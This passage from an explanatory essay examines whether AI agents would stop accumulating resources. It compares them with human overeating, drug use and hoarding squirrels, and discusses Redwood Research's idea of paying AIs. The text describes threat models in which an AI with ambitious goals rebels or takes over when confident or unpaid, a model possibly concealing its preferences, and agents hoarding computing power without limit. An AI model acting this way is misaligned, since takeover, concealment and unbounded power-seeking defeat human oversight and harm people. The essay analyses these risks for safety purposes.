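Redwood Research says the policy can fail if the AI also has ambitious goals, such as gaining long-term power. Once the preferences that need few resources are satisfied, the ambitious ones may drive the AI's behaviour. If ambitious preferences made up 10% of an AI's motivation, satisfying the other 90% would leave it motivated almost entirely by ambition, although the threat of losing its payment would still restrain it. An organised opposition can similarly become more dangerous to a government when its members no longer have to spend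 their time finding food.

Payment also does little if the AI is confident it can take over. A very capable AI might be right, and a weaker one might overestimate its chances. Redwood Research therefore does not expect the policy to work indefinitely as AI systems become more powerful.

The AI may also doubt that developers will keep their promise. The table shows that even a perfectly satisfiable AI has reason to rebel at low odds of success if it does not expect payment. Developers have great influence over what an AI believes, so it could reasonably suspect them of planting its memories of past payments. Redwood Research wants developers to keep their promises even in experiments, partly for this reason.

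Developers would also have to find out what the AI wants. When Redwood Research tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having such preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for doing the task well. The model may have no hidden preferences of this kind, or it may have been unwilling to reveal them.

Satisfied AIs might also become lazy. Training them to work hard despite guaranteed payment could cause what Redwood Research calls "hedonic adaptation", in which cheap payments no longer satisfy them. If each payment raised the AI's target, as each dose does in the homeostatic model of cocaine use, an initially cheap preference would become expensive to satisfy.

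### Training with plenty

Natural selection could not prepare people for supermarkets before supermarkets existed, but developers can prepare an agent for abundance by giving it a simulated budget a thousand times larger than its task requires and rewarding it for leaving what it doesn't need. They can also observe agents in use and retrain those that hoard, whereas natural selection changes a species only from one generation to the next. Agents have to encounter such surpluses often enough in training, though, as the key-collecting agents showed.

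Developers can largely choose whether to include an abundance of familiar resources, such as money and computing time, in training. They might leave it out because simulations are expensive, because they cannot say how much is enough, or because they prefer an agent that never stops earning. It is harder to include powers that nobody has thought of yet, and Byrnes's story is most relevant to these. The argument from human history is therefore stronger for an agent that invents new technologies than for one that suddenly receives more money.

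### Eating is not accumulating

Overeating is excess consumption, which the body limits both within a meal and over several years. Money, computing power and influence are means to other things. An agent has no organ that fills up as it acquires them, and the resources it already has often make additional ones more useful. For example, a second factory may be worth more to a firm that already has a delivery network.

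To see the effect in the stopping rule, suppose the starting pull is 10, each unit adds 2 to the satiation signal, and acquisition is free. Each unit the agent holds also adds some amount to the pull of the next.

| Pull added by each unit held | Agent stops at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 units |
| 1 | 10 units |
| 1.5 | 20 units |
| 1.9 | 100 units |
| 2 | no stop |

Food is usually near the top of the table. If the resources an agent accumulates belong near the bottom, a small change in how useful they are could greatly shift the point at which it stops accumulating them, or remove that point entirely. Relying on evidence from meals would then lead us to underestimate the danger.

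Human overconsumption could also lead us to overestimate how much an AI agent would accumulate. People have an evolved appetite for food, while an agent may value computing power only as a means to its goals. A builder with enough bricks for a wall needs no more unless there is another wall to build. An agent with a limited task would likewise want limited resources, apart from a margin for error and any unrelated wants that training gave it. It would accumulate without limit only if its goal were open-ended or it came to want the resources for their own sake.

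The squirrels that Yudkowsky and Soares describe are a closer parallel than people eating dessert. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to hide them, without necessarily knowing that they will feed it in winter. According to a few studies, squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. An animal can therefore evolve a drive to collect resources without understanding their use. We would learn more about accumulation from testing how much squirrels hide when nuts are unlimited than from another trial of unlimited cake. We would also learn more from studying how people behave when money or authority is very easy to gain.

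### How far would the limit move?

In the first inpatient trial, people ate about a fifth more on the ultra-processed diet. If an agent's limit rose by the same proportion, it would reserve about five hours of computing time for a four-hour job, which would be wasteful but hardly alarming. If its limit vanished, it would reserve all the time it was offered, even 4,000 hours. Most evidence from human eating supports the milder outcome. Drug use can come closer to the severe one, though much depends on access and what else is available.

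Even a limit that holds may be too high to be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI content with a single solar system would not necessarily leave anything for people, because it would start with Earth. But an agent with no limit of its own may do little harm if it has a budget it cannot change. The harm depends on where the agent stops, how much people need, and whether anyone can enforce an outside limit before the agent reaches its own.

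People exposed to the same rich food differ greatly in how much weight they gain. Copies of one AI model, however, start with the same learned parameters, so if one fails to stop when resources become plentiful, many others in similar circumstances probably will too. Averages from a varied human population would do little to predict such a widespread failure.
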